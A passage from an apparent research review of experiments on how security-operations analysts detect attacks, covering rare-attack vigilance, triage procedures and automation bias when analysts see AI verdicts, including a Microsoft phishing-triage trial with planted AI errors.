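Layman and Roden suggest that they found no clear loss of sensitivity because attacks in their experiment were not rare enough. This is consistent with Sawyer and Hancock's results. Layman and Roden's 86% group had an attack rate of 14%, which lies between Sawyer and Hancock's two higher rates, and attacks became clearly more likely to succeed only at the lowest rate, 1%. However, the tasks also differed. Layman and Roden's participants judged alerts that a detector had already picked out, one at a time. In Sawyer and Hancock's email experiment, people had to spot attacks among ordinary messages while doing other work, which is closer to catching attacks a machine has missed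 than to dismissing its false alarms.

Sawyer and Hancock also argue that as automatic filters remove more attacks, the remaining ones become rarer and people become more likely to miss them. They call this the "prevalence paradox". It suggests that people will get worse at rejecting a machine's mistaken all-clears as the machine improves, even if their skill and motivation stay the same.

An earlier experiment suggests that pace also matters. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) asked 24 volunteers to watch a display of network addresses for 40 minutes and press a key whenever a new entry matched one already on the screen. Matches represented attacks and appeared in either 5% or 20% of updates. Six people worked in each of four conditions.

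| Share of updates with an attack | Caught at 8 updates a minute | Caught at 16 updates a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 56% |
| 20% | 89% | 77% |

Rarity made no difference at the slower pace, but at the faster pace people caught 21 percentage points fewer of the rare attacks. With so few people in each condition, this difference between the two paces fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Still, it could also explain Layman and Roden's result, since their participants worked at their own pace. Detection also dropped from about 80% in the first half hour of the session to 69% in the last ten minutes.

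In a dissertation, Sawyer (2015) also found that in simulations of driving, cyberattack and battlefield decisions, people were more accurate when targets were more frequent. The prevalence effect is therefore not limited to one display or kind of attack.

### Irrelevant alerts and a time limit

If false alarms take time to check, they should cause people to miss attacks when time is short. In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) tested something close to this with 124 master's students, working in 63 small groups on a copy of a real university SOC. About half the groups used the detector's default rules. The others used a version that produced fewer alerts because it left out the 14% of active rules that reported things the university did not care about, such as chat software and the anonymity network Tor.

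The researchers replayed recorded network traffic from working hours and inserted two attacks. One imitated Mirai, malware that guesses passwords, and raised several high-priority alerts. The other exploited a flaw in the mail server Exim and raised only one. Neither attack triggered any of the removed rules, so both versions showed the same evidence of the attacks. The groups had 50 minutes.

- The Exim attack appeared in the reports of 28% of groups with the default rules and 55% of groups with the quieter version, a significant difference.
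- The Mirai attack appeared in the reports of 31% and 39%, which could easily be chance.
- Among groups that found an attack, those with the quieter version were no better at working out what the attacker had done.

A single important alert was therefore much easier to miss among irrelevant ones, while an attack that raised several alerts was less affected. Unlike Layman and Roden's participants, these students could not respond to extra false alarms by working longer, and more of them missed the harder attack.

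Even with the quieter version, 45% of groups did not report the Exim attack, although the researchers had told everyone to expect at least one attack and offered extra exam credit for identifying an attacker. Under both versions, most reports were about something other than the planted attacks. Students lost nothing by reporting a false alarm, which probably encouraged such reports.

Rosso and colleagues meant the experiment as a trial of a method that working SOCs could use on themselves. It has four steps:

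1. Collect recordings of the network traffic that different stages of an attack produce.
2. Combine them into a complete attack, and change the addresses to match the organisation's own network.
3. Replay the attack into the SOC's sensors, so that its alerts arrive in the queue like any others.
4. Compare the analysts' reports with the details of the attack.

Planting test attacks lets a SOC estimate how many attacks its analysts wrongly close, which its ordinary records don't show. The estimate could be too low, though, because planting attacks makes attacks more common. If the prevalence effect holds, analysts who see a test attack every week will be more alert than analysts who see a real one every year.

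### What helps people decide

In *Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator*, Sommestad and Hunstad (2013) tested whether a person improves on the detector alone. They staged attacks on five computer networks over four days and compared the detector's alarms with the output of a system administrator who used the detector. The administrator significantly increased the share of alarms that were attacks, without significantly reducing the chance of detecting an attack. This is close to the best result that filtering can achieve, and better than the result assumed in the previous section's simulation.

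**Seeing more attacks in training.** In *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance* (2012), Dutt, Ahn and colleagues trained 38 people on ten sets of 25 network events. For 20 people, 12% of the events were threats, and for the other 18, 52% were. A threat was any event that an outsider had started and came with an alert, but participants had to work out this rule themselves. After each set, they learned how many threats they had caught and missed, but not which ones.

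Everyone then judged a final set in which 32% of events were threats. People who had trained with frequent threats caught 81% of them, and the others caught 37%. The first group also raised more false alarms, 8% against 4%, but that difference was not significant. Training with frequent threats therefore seems to have mostly improved people's ability to recognise threats, not just their willingness to report them.

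The participants' written explanations suggest why. Those who saw many threats learned to check who had started an event and whether it had an alert, the two things that mattered. Those who saw few often relied on the word "malicious" in the description, which was a poor clue. Training with unrealistically many attacks may teach people what to look for faster than realistic training.

Training with frequent threats may also teach people to expect too many. Dutt and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to their data and used it to predict what would happen if only 4% of events were threats, a lower rate than anyone in the experiment faced. In the model, people trained with frequent threats caught 76% of threats and wrongly flagged 16% of harmless events. Those trained with rare threats caught 46% and wrongly flagged 4%. About 17% of the events the first group flagged would therefore be real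 threats, compared with about 32% for the second group.

Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) compared general security expertise with knowledge of the specific network in a simulated triage task. According to Layman and Roden's summary, general expertise helped people detect attacks, but knowledge of the network had more influence on the accuracy of their decisions. For example, a person who knows that the finance team runs an unusual backup job every Friday has evidence that the detector lacks.

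**Following a procedure.** Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, worked with ten newly hired junior analysts at a commercial SOC in the Netherlands. Five of them followed a written procedure with four stages:

1. Check whether the alert is relevant, including how specific its rule is and whether the customer wants such activity monitored.
2. Look at the alert's history and at other alerts around the same time.
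3. Examine the logs and the behaviour of the affected computer.
4. Look for evidence of who the attacker is and whether the attack succeeded.

In this procedure, the analyst makes the final decision. Each analyst judged 80 alerts from a set of 200, most of them from a real customer's network and 22 from injected attacks. The SOC's tier 2 analyst supplied the correct answers for 50 of the alerts.

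| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts worth escalating, judged correctly | 39 of 44 (89%) | 29 of 44 (66%) |
| Alerts not worth escalating, judged correctly | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |

Analysts without a procedure dismissed false alarms as well as those with one, but wrongly dismissed three times as many alerts that deserved escalation. A test that used only false alarms would not have shown this difference.

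The comparison has weaknesses. Kersten and colleagues gave the procedure to the first five recruits and used the next five for comparison, rather than assigning them at random. The first five also had extra training. Two people in the second group made 9 of its 15 wrong dismissals, and with so few analysts, a couple of weak recruits can account for much of the gap.

The analysts' explanations make the result more convincing. Those without the procedure often dismissed an alert after a single check. One closed an alert about a computer in contact with an attacker's server because the connection contained only ten packets of data, below a threshold of 50. That threshold came from alerts about password guessing.

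Another case comes closest in these experiments to what Axelsson predicted. An alert matched a connection to the known fingerprint of a piece of banking malware. Harmless programs often share such fingerprints, and analysts had seen many false alarms of this type. Two of them dismissed the alert, which was real. An analyst with the procedure also expected a false alarm, remarking that this type "is never interesting for us", but escalated the alert because of other evidence. All of these analysts were new to the job, so the habit did not take years of false alarms to form, but it applied only to this kind of alert.

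Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) followed up at the same SOC in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*. They recorded five junior analysts thinking aloud through 400 investigations. The analysts considered an alert's history or related alerts in only 48% of them, often from memory. Four later recruits used a tool that displayed the stages of the procedure and fetched some of the information. They considered related alerts in 89% of their 36 investigations, and needed a median of 5.5 steps for an attack instead of 8. The researchers did not measure whether the analysts were right, so the improvement in accuracy from 2023 has not been retested there.

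### Conditions that laboratories have not reproduced

The lowest attack rate in any of these experiments was 1%. In the previous section's example, 0.6% of alerts are real, and one working SOC measured 0.01%. Such low rates are hard to study because each participant has to see enough attacks to measure how often they miss them. Showing each participant ten attacks at a rate of 0.6% would require about 1,680 alerts. Reviewing them would take ten hours at the speed of Layman and Roden's 86% group, or 140 hours at five minutes per alert. At 0.01%, each participant would need 100,000 alerts. Extending Sawyer and Hancock's curve to those rates would be guesswork, since accuracy cannot keep falling by the same amount indefinitely.

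Most of the participants were students. Layman and Roden point out that many SOCs give triage to novices, so students may be a fair stand-in for new tier 1 analysts, but they are a poorer one for people who have watched the same network for years. Even experienced people may neglect base rates. *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers* (2026) reports an experiment with expert red-teamers, who attack systems to test them. A server showed signs of a weakness that was extremely unlikely in its context, and the experts performed worse because they ignored how unlikely it was. However, they were trying to break in rather than triage alerts.

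The alerts were also simpler than real ones. Every impossible-travel alert had the same six kinds of information, and the playbook contained what people needed to interpret them. Participants spent about 20 seconds on each alert, while the university SOC team described earlier spent 9 to 18 minutes on each real one, much of it finding the relevant records. No attacker in the experiment was trying to look harmless. An intruder who knew that analysts treat a login through a mobile carrier as a likely sign of a travelling phone could use a mobile carrier, and the analysts who had learned the playbook best might then be the most likely to close the alert.

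## Experiments in which analysts see an AI's verdict

In a randomised trial of a Microsoft product, analysts missed 46% of the attacks that an AI had wrongly cleared, while analysts working without the AI missed 17%. The AI's false alarms had a much smaller effect, if any. Most people in this section's experiments see a machine's conclusion, often with its reasons, as well as the alert and some evidence that people saw in the previous section's experiments.

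Psychologists use the term automation bias for accepting a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as both overlooking problems that an automated system fails to flag and acting on the system's incorrect advice. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, warned that the risk grows as SOCs automate more of their work.

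### How the Microsoft trial worked

Many companies let employees report suspicious emails, and most of the reported emails are harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that triages these reports. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the agent with 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft. Bono works for Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in the result.

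Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, the text, a list of links and safe copies of attachments. Bono randomly divided the analysts into three groups.

- **No AI (52 people).** The emails came in random order, and nothing mentioned an AI.
- **Ordering only (59 people).** The emails that the AI had flagged came first, but nobody told the analysts about the AI.
- **Verdicts (56 people).** The emails came in the same order, and the analysts also saw the AI's verdict on each one and a short explanation.

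The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. To make a false all-clear, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email and attached an explanation that the agent had written for a similar harmless one. An email impersonating Microsoft 365, for example, received the explanation for a harmless Microsoft 365 message. Bono also planted false alarms on harmless emails. Every queue had the same mix:

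| | AI verdict: malicious | AI verdict: not malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email | 4 | 1 (planted error) |
| Harmless email | 1 (planted error) | 19 |

Bono told the verdicts group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% correct, which exactly matched the queue (4 of 5 and 19 of 20). Analysts in a working SOC would rarely know an AI's accuracy so precisely.

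Analysts scored four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one point for a harmless one. Bono ranked them on accuracy and speed together and paid $85 to the top tenth, $70 to the next tenth and $55 to the tenth after that. Everyone else who made an honest effort received $35. An analyst who checked every verdict carefully could therefore earn less for being slow.

### Mistaken all-clears

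| | With AI verdicts | Without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the AI wrongly cleared: missed | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Harmless emails the AI cleared: dismissed | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Attacks the AI flagged: caught | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless emails the AI wrongly flagged: upheld | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |

Each person saw only one mistaken all-clear, so the first row compares about 26 of 56 people with 9 of 52. The difference is 29 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points. Even at the low end, about 12 points, the AI's verdict made analysts noticeably more likely to miss an attack.

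Correct all-clears also helped analysts, who dismissed 86% of the harmless emails when they saw one, against 65% without AI. On the emails that the AI cleared, analysts were about equally good at telling attacks from harmless emails without the AI (d′ of about 1.3) and with it (about 1.2), but those who saw an all-clear needed more evidence before calling an email malicious.

Some of that extra caution was reasonable. The AI's all-clear lowered the chance that an email was malicious from 20% to 5%, and under the trial's scoring, calling an email malicious raised the expected score only if that chance was above 20%. An analyst who believed the stated accuracy should have overridden an all-clear only on evidence at least 4.75 times as likely to appear in a malicious email as in a harmless one.

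Under the trial's scoring, analysts who saw the AI's verdicts would have averaged 18.5 out of a possible 23 points on the 20 emails the AI had cleared, compared with 15.7 for analysts without AI. Someone who accepted every all-clear without looking at the emails would have earned 19.

For every 20 cleared emails, analysts who saw the AI's verdicts missed 0.29 more attacks than analysts without AI and escalated about four fewer harmless emails. If a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a needless escalation, the analysts without AI made better decisions.

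The order of the emails may have caused some of the misses. In the verdicts group, the malicious email that the AI wrongly cleared was the only malicious one among the last 20. Analysts without AI saw the same kind of email in a randomly ordered queue where one in five was malicious. Because of the prevalence effect, the verdicts group might have missed more attacks even if it had ignored the AI. The ordering-only group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its results could show whether the order mattered, but Bono's published comparison of the planted errors omits that group.

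### Mistaken malicious verdicts

Bono concludes that analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". This is strictly true, since analysts who saw the verdicts rejected 46% of the AI's false alarms and 12% of its correct malicious verdicts.

However, the trial was too small to show that the verdicts had no influence. Each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, and the difference of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the AI's verdict might have made people anywhere from 13 points less likely to 25 points more likely to uphold a false alarm. The trial would have needed about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect.

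About half the analysts in each group, with and without AI, wrongly flagged the harmless email chosen for the planted false alarm. These emails were difficult even without AI, as analysts working without it wrongly flagged 48% of them, compared with 35% of the other harmless emails. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that people can reliably dismiss an AI's false alarms, even if the AI isn't what misleads them.

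Bono also points out that analysts with verdicts spent more time on malicious emails, an average of 2.8 minutes each against 1.9. (The paper labels these figures as seconds, but they fit its totals for the whole queue only if they are minutes.) The analysts may have investigated the AI's malicious verdicts carefully. But four of the five malicious emails were among the first five in their queue, when people were still learning the task and probably working more slowly.

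### Hiding what the AI clears

Microsoft's product closes the emails the agent judges harmless, so analysts review only the ones it flags. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign protocol" and argues that the trial supports it because analysts tend to agree when the AI judges an email harmless, so showing them these emails takes time and adds little protection.

Bono estimated the results by combining the analysts' decisions on flagged emails with the AI's verdicts on the rest, because no group in the trial worked this way. The table shows the estimates for a queue in which about 12% of emails are malicious, as in the original 93 emails.

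| | No AI | Cleared emails hidden, AI makes no errors | Cleared emails hidden, AI has 80% sensitivity and precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Sensitivity | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| Attacks found per minute, compared with no AI | 1 | 6.5 times | 5.0 times |

The gain in speed is large, but it falls to 3.1 times if 20% of emails are malicious and the AI has 80% sensitivity and precision. Bono attributes about 83% of the gain to hiding the cleared emails and the rest to the verdicts and explanations. Precision in the middle column is perfect because the AI in this set-up never flags a harmless email, so analysts have no false alarms to uphold.

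The measure of speed leaves out the attacks that the AI clears. Bono calculates it as

attacks found per minute = AI's precision × share of flagged attacks that analysts confirm ÷ minutes per flagged email.

This formula does not include the AI's sensitivity, so an AI that wrongly cleared half of all attacks but never flagged a harmless email would produce the same 6.5-fold gain.

Hiding the emails the AI cleared also prevents analysts from overriding a false all-clear. In the trial, analysts who saw those emails caught 54% of the attacks the AI had missed. If the AI flags 80% of attacks, analysts who review every email would catch about 81% of attacks (0.80 × 88% + 0.20 × 54%), while those who see only the flagged emails would catch about 70% (0.80 × 88%).

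Bono reports that the loss of sensitivity compared with no AI, 4 percentage points after adjusting for the analysts' experience, was not statistically significant (p = 0.497). But that p-value implies a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the trial was too imprecise to show whether sensitivity stayed within about 3 points of manual work, which was one of Bono's research questions.

### When the trade is worthwhile

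Analysts who saw the verdicts confirmed 88% of the attacks that the AI flagged. When the other emails are hidden, the share of attacks caught is therefore 88% of the AI's sensitivity. Matching the 79% that analysts caught without AI requires

0.88 × AI sensitivity ≥ 0.79, or a sensitivity of at least 90%.

This threshold does not depend on how common attacks are. It may be slightly low, because the trial's results for individual types of email imply that analysts without AI caught about 82% of attacks, which would raise the threshold to 93%.

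The agent may not have met that standard. It caught all 11 malicious emails in the original set, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 76%. Bono says the 80% sensitivity used in the trial is close to what Microsoft measured internally on large random samples. At that sensitivity, hiding the cleared emails would make analysts much faster but let more attacks through than manual review. Bono tested the agent before its general release and expected later versions to be more accurate.

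An organisation that already uses the AI faces a different choice, which is whether analysts should also review the emails it clears. The attack rate matters a great deal here. Analysts with verdicts spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email. If they continued to catch 54% of the attacks that the AI missed, the time they would spend on cleared emails for each additional attack caught would be:

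| Share of reported emails that are malicious | AI catches 80% of attacks | AI catches 95% | AI catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 hours | 4.2 hours | 21 hours |
| 12% | 2.0 hours | 7.9 hours | 39 hours |
| 1% | 28 hours | 110 hours | 549 hours |

(These figures assume that 80% of the AI's malicious verdicts are correct.)

In the top left cell, which has the same mix as the trial, analysts would escalate about five harmless emails for each extra attack they catch. They should probably keep reviewing the cleared emails, since a successful phishing attack can easily cost more than an hour of work. In the bottom right cell, they would spend 549 hours and escalate about 2,600 harmless emails to catch one attack. Almost any other use of their time would be better.

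The real costs could be higher than those in the table. Analysts might catch fewer than 54% of the AI's misses if those misses became rarer, because of the prevalence effect and because analysts would have good reason to trust the AI more.

An organisation that hides the emails the AI has cleared also needs another way to measure the AI's sensitivity, because its analysts will no longer see the phishing emails the AI missed. It could plant known phishing emails among the reports, much as Rosso and colleagues planted attacks in a copy of a university SOC.

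Analysts may not object to this division of work. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated, with little interest in sharing them. But the survey measured preferences, and analysts may not know which arrangement catches the most attacks.

### The Cloud Security Alliance and Dropzone study

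*Beyond the Hype* (2025), published by the industry association Cloud Security Alliance in the same month as Microsoft's study, found larger benefits from AI but did not test whether people could catch the AI's mistakes. The study randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident response experience to investigate two simulated alerts, either with an AI agent from Dropzone AI or with ordinary tools.

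One alert was about access to files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the other was about failed logins to Microsoft accounts. Participants had to decide whether each alert needed further action. The accuracy figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), and the times come from Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*.

| | With Dropzone AI | Without it |
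|---|---|---|
| Storage alert: correct conclusions | 97% | 68% |
| Login alert: correct conclusions | 85% | 63% |
| Storage alert: average time | 58 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Login alert: average time | 30 minutes | 78 minutes |

The study's headline finding is that AI made analysts "22–29% more accurate" and 45–61% faster. The accuracy figures are percentage-point differences, and the relative gains in accuracy were 35% and 43%.

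Published accounts of the accuracy results conflict. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives 86% and 81% for the group without AI, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2025) reports a 22-point gain for the first alert and a 29-point gain for the second, the reverse of the figures in the table.

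None of these accounts mentions a wrong output from the AI, whether planted or accidental. Virtualization Review quotes the report as focusing on investigations "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding", and a Dropzone AI article says that both alerts were of a kind that had already passed initial triage. If both cases required further action, a person who always agreed with a malicious verdict would have scored 100%.

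The study therefore shows that people can work faster and reach better conclusions with an AI that is usually right. It gives no evidence about overriding a false alarm or a mistaken all-clear. People who used the AI still reached the wrong conclusion in 3% and 15% of cases, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the AI misled them or they rejected correct advice.

People with and without AI both rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, according to Virtualization Review, which takes this as a sign that the AI did not create false assurance. But people without AI were wrong in about a third of cases, and those with it were much more accurate, so confidence would have been a poor guide to which conclusions needed a second look.

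Dropzone AI says it commissioned the study. The Cloud Security Alliance says Dropzone AI supported the project but had no influence on the research or its publication.

### Do explanations help?

Analysts might more easily notice an AI's bad verdicts if they could see why it reached them. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation, using 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation.

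| Explanation | Correct decisions | Decisions changed after reading it | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bar showing the AI's confidence | 65% | 12% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 18% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 19% | 21.2 seconds |
| A confidence bar, with the reasoning available on request | 82% | 23% | 19.1 seconds |

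An explanation of the third kind might be that the AI would have given an alert lower priority if the internet address had not been on a list of known threats. Some versions let people adjust the facts and see how the recommendation changed. Participants were more accurate with the third kind than with the first two, but found it the most demanding.

Rajhans describes the 23% in the last row as "justified" reversals. However, the experiment counted every change to an initial judgement, and the published results do not show how many were for the better. Each percentage comes from 96 decisions, so the explanations changed about 12 decisions with the confidence bar and 22 with the combined display.

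With the confidence bar, people changed 12% of their decisions and ended up right 65% of the time, so at most 77% of their first judgements were right. With the combined display, they ended up right 82% of the time. If their first judgements were equally accurate with both displays, the combined display's explanations must have led them to correct more mistakes than they introduced. But the experiment had no condition without explanations, and Rajhans does not report how often the AI was wrong, so the results don't show whether explanations help people override bad advice. Some novices accepted the written reasoning uncritically.

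*You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge worked with an AI to decide whether to block internet domains as malicious. The AI's explanations did not improve their performance. People with relevant knowledge trusted the AI less after using it with explanations, apparently because its reasoning did not match their own criteria. Lower trust would help only if people distrusted the AI mainly when it was wrong, and the lack of improvement suggests that they did not.

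An explanation can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. In Microsoft's trial, the mistaken all-clears came with plausible explanations because the agent had written those explanations for similar emails that were harmless. Participants always saw the verdict and the explanation together, so it is unclear which of them was persuasive.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

An AI can also select the relevant evidence and leave the conclusion to the analyst. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 13 people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before. They classified records of network activity using either all the available data or only the parts an AI had selected. With the selected data, they also saw how each item counted for or against each type of attack, but no recommendation.

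Accuracy rose from 65% with all the data to 87% with the selection, and the time per alert fell from 187 seconds to 142. Each person judged four alerts in each condition: two easy ones, a difficult false positive and a difficult false negative.

| | Correct with all the data | Correct with the AI's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Easy attack | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Easy harmless event | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
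| Difficult false positive | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Difficult false negative | 11 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

Most of the improvement came from the difficult false positives, which nobody had judged correctly with all the data. Even with the AI's help, nearly half the participants got them wrong. The experiment therefore gives some support for using AI to help people dismiss false alarms, but participants had little room to improve on missed attacks.

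In a final condition, participants could switch between the AI's selection and the full data, and their accuracy fell back to 65%. Nobody judged the difficult false positive correctly, and only 8 of 13 recognised the difficult attack. Singh and colleagues always put this condition last, so tiredness may have contributed. But participants also said that the two views sometimes pointed to different answers and that they didn't know which to believe. Analysts with more experience might have made better use of the extra data.

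*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested more directly what happens when the AI is wrong. People judged whether statements were true, with several forms of AI assistance. In cases where the AI was unsure, showing people only its search results and evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when its judgement was correct. When its judgement was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, which was not a significant difference. This was the only form of assistance that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. No published trial has repeated this comparison with SOC analysts and planted errors.

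### People who reject correct advice

People can trust an AI too little as well as too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the United States Military Academy with members of the general public on an identification task. Participants made their own identification, then received advice from an AI or another source. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

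This result may differ from that of Microsoft's trial because the two experiments presented the advice differently. In the military task, people had already committed to an answer before they saw advice that contradicted it, whereas Microsoft's trial showed the verdict from the start. The military experiment also tested only whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they overlook something that a machine has failed to flag. Asking analysts to record their own judgement before seeing an AI's all-clear might therefore reduce missed attacks, but it might also take more time and lead them to reject more correct advice.

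People's first experiences with an AI may also affect how they treat it later. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed people using an AI tool in a simulated SOC. Some began accepting its recommendations almost automatically after it was right several times. Others lost trust after an early mistake and kept overriding it even when it became more accurate. People were also more likely to accept recommendations worded confidently than those worded cautiously.

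These observations are weak evidence that early mistakes cause lasting distrust. Malamas and Koutras gave all participants the same alerts in the same order, so everyone had the same chance to see the early errors. Participants may have differed because some were more sceptical from the start or more likely to notice a mistake. A stronger test would randomly assign some analysts to see the AI fail early and others late, then give both groups the same mistaken all-clears.

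## Experiments on time pressure, and how much time analysts have

In an experiment with logic puzzles, people who saw an AI's advice first matched 41% of its faulty answers without a time limit and 59% with one. Analysts often work in a hurry too, because alerts pile up and some intruders steal data within minutes. Having too little time to judge an alert is a different problem from leaving it unopened for hours, and fixing one can worsen the other.

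### Advice before or after a person's own answer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked paid online participants to treat imaginary sick aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a valid but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a short reason each time.

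Some participants saw the AI's advice together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers. The researchers created time pressure with a countdown for the session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle. The timer turned red after 60 seconds, but people could keep working. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that a participant matched.

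In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When advice was shown first, over-reliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). People who had worked with a timer kept hurrying after it disappeared, which probably made the comparison less clear. The second experiment therefore had each of 316 people work for 20 minutes either with timers or without them.

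| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Over-reliance, no timers | Over-reliance, timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – | 44 |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% | 41 |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% | 55 |

This time, the rise in over-reliance on advice shown first was significant (p = 0.008). Among people with timers, those who answered before seeing the AI's advice matched fewer of its faulty recommendations but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. Without timers, the order did not significantly affect over-reliance or speed.

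Scores with the AI hardly fell under time pressure, partly because hurried people had more to gain from its help. Hurried people working alone scored 0.51, while the AI alone scored 0.70. Copying the AI was a sensible way to save time in a game where every puzzle counted equally. In a SOC, the harm from one wrongly accepted all-clear can outweigh many minutes saved, so the rise in over-reliance matters more than the steady average score.

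People who over-relied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten. The published test statistics imply that about two-thirds of participants stayed in the same half of the over-reliance ranking, compared with the half expected by chance. Personality questionnaires predicted over-reliance weakly at best, so a SOC would probably learn more about which analysts over-rely by planting errors than by using questionnaires.

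Swaroop and colleagues also found that, on hard puzzles with timers, answering first raised over-reliers' scores from 55% to 70% but slowed the other participants without making them noticeably more accurate. This analysis was exploratory and used a small part of the sample.

### Why hurried people might follow the first answer they see

Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the AI's advice acts as an anchor, a starting point that people move away from only with mental effort. People in a hurry would stop adjusting sooner, so their final answers would stay closer to the advice. The experiments did not test this explanation directly, and participants who deliberately copied the AI to save time would have produced much the same results.

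*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had before giving a first answer from the time they had afterwards to weigh the AI's suggestion. People followed the suggestion more often when they had more time to weigh it. The effect of time before the first answer depended on the task. Anchoring could explain both these results and those of the puzzle experiment, although they seem to contradict each other. Cao's participants may have been anchored to their own first answer, and hurried people may have moved too little from it towards the AI's.

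If so, analysts who answer first may keep mistakes that the AI would have corrected, much as people in the military experiment rejected correct advice. Swaroop and colleagues raise a similar concern about experts. They cite *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment on reading X-rays in which some participants had to give a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Giving a diagnosis first made no difference to how long participants took.

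Early access to an AI can also help people in a hurry. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people conflicting documents about a polluted water supply and asked them to justify a decision in an essay. Among people given only ten minutes, those who had a chatbot for the first third of the task scored 3.80 on average, against 2.75 for those without one. With 30 minutes, those who started on their own tended to do better. The researchers planted no errors in the chatbot's answers, so the result shows the value of early help from a mostly reliable AI. The form of the help may matter too. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time limits and incentives sometimes improved people's use of advice and sometimes worsened it, depending on how the advice was explained.

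### Pathologists with a ten-second timer

Time pressure had a smaller effect on experienced professionals. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They worked alone at first, and two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images, a ten-second countdown ran and the picture blurred before it finished. The researchers measured agreement with the AI as

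distance from first estimate to final estimate ÷ (that distance + distance from final estimate to AI's estimate).

A score of 0 means the expert kept the first estimate, and 1 means the expert adopted the AI's. The average score rose from 0.49 without the timer to 0.55 with it. The difference has a margin of error of about ±0.04 and is statistically significant (p = 0.005 in a one-sided test, or about 0.009 in a two-sided one). It is small, though. If an expert's first estimate was 40% and the AI's was 60%, the final estimate would be about 49.8% without the timer and 51% with it.

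The score counts agreement with the AI whether or not the AI was right, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. It may also exaggerate the AI's influence, because experts who ignored the AI but happened to guess differently the second time would still score above zero, and hurried guesses probably vary more.

Rosbach and colleagues also found that experts gave more weight to the AI's wrong estimate when it resembled their own earlier mistake. Time pressure seemed to weaken this tendency. An AI that had learned from how analysts closed past alerts might repeat their mistakes, which would make its errors especially hard for them to catch.

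### How far these results apply to alert triage

The AI in Swaroop's experiment gave a wrong or inferior answer 40% of the time, and the prevalence effect suggests that people would miss a larger share of errors if errors were rarer. The puzzles were also unfamiliar, which may have made everyone think carefully. Swaroop and colleagues point out that this could have reduced the benefit of answering first, so the benefit might be larger in routine work.

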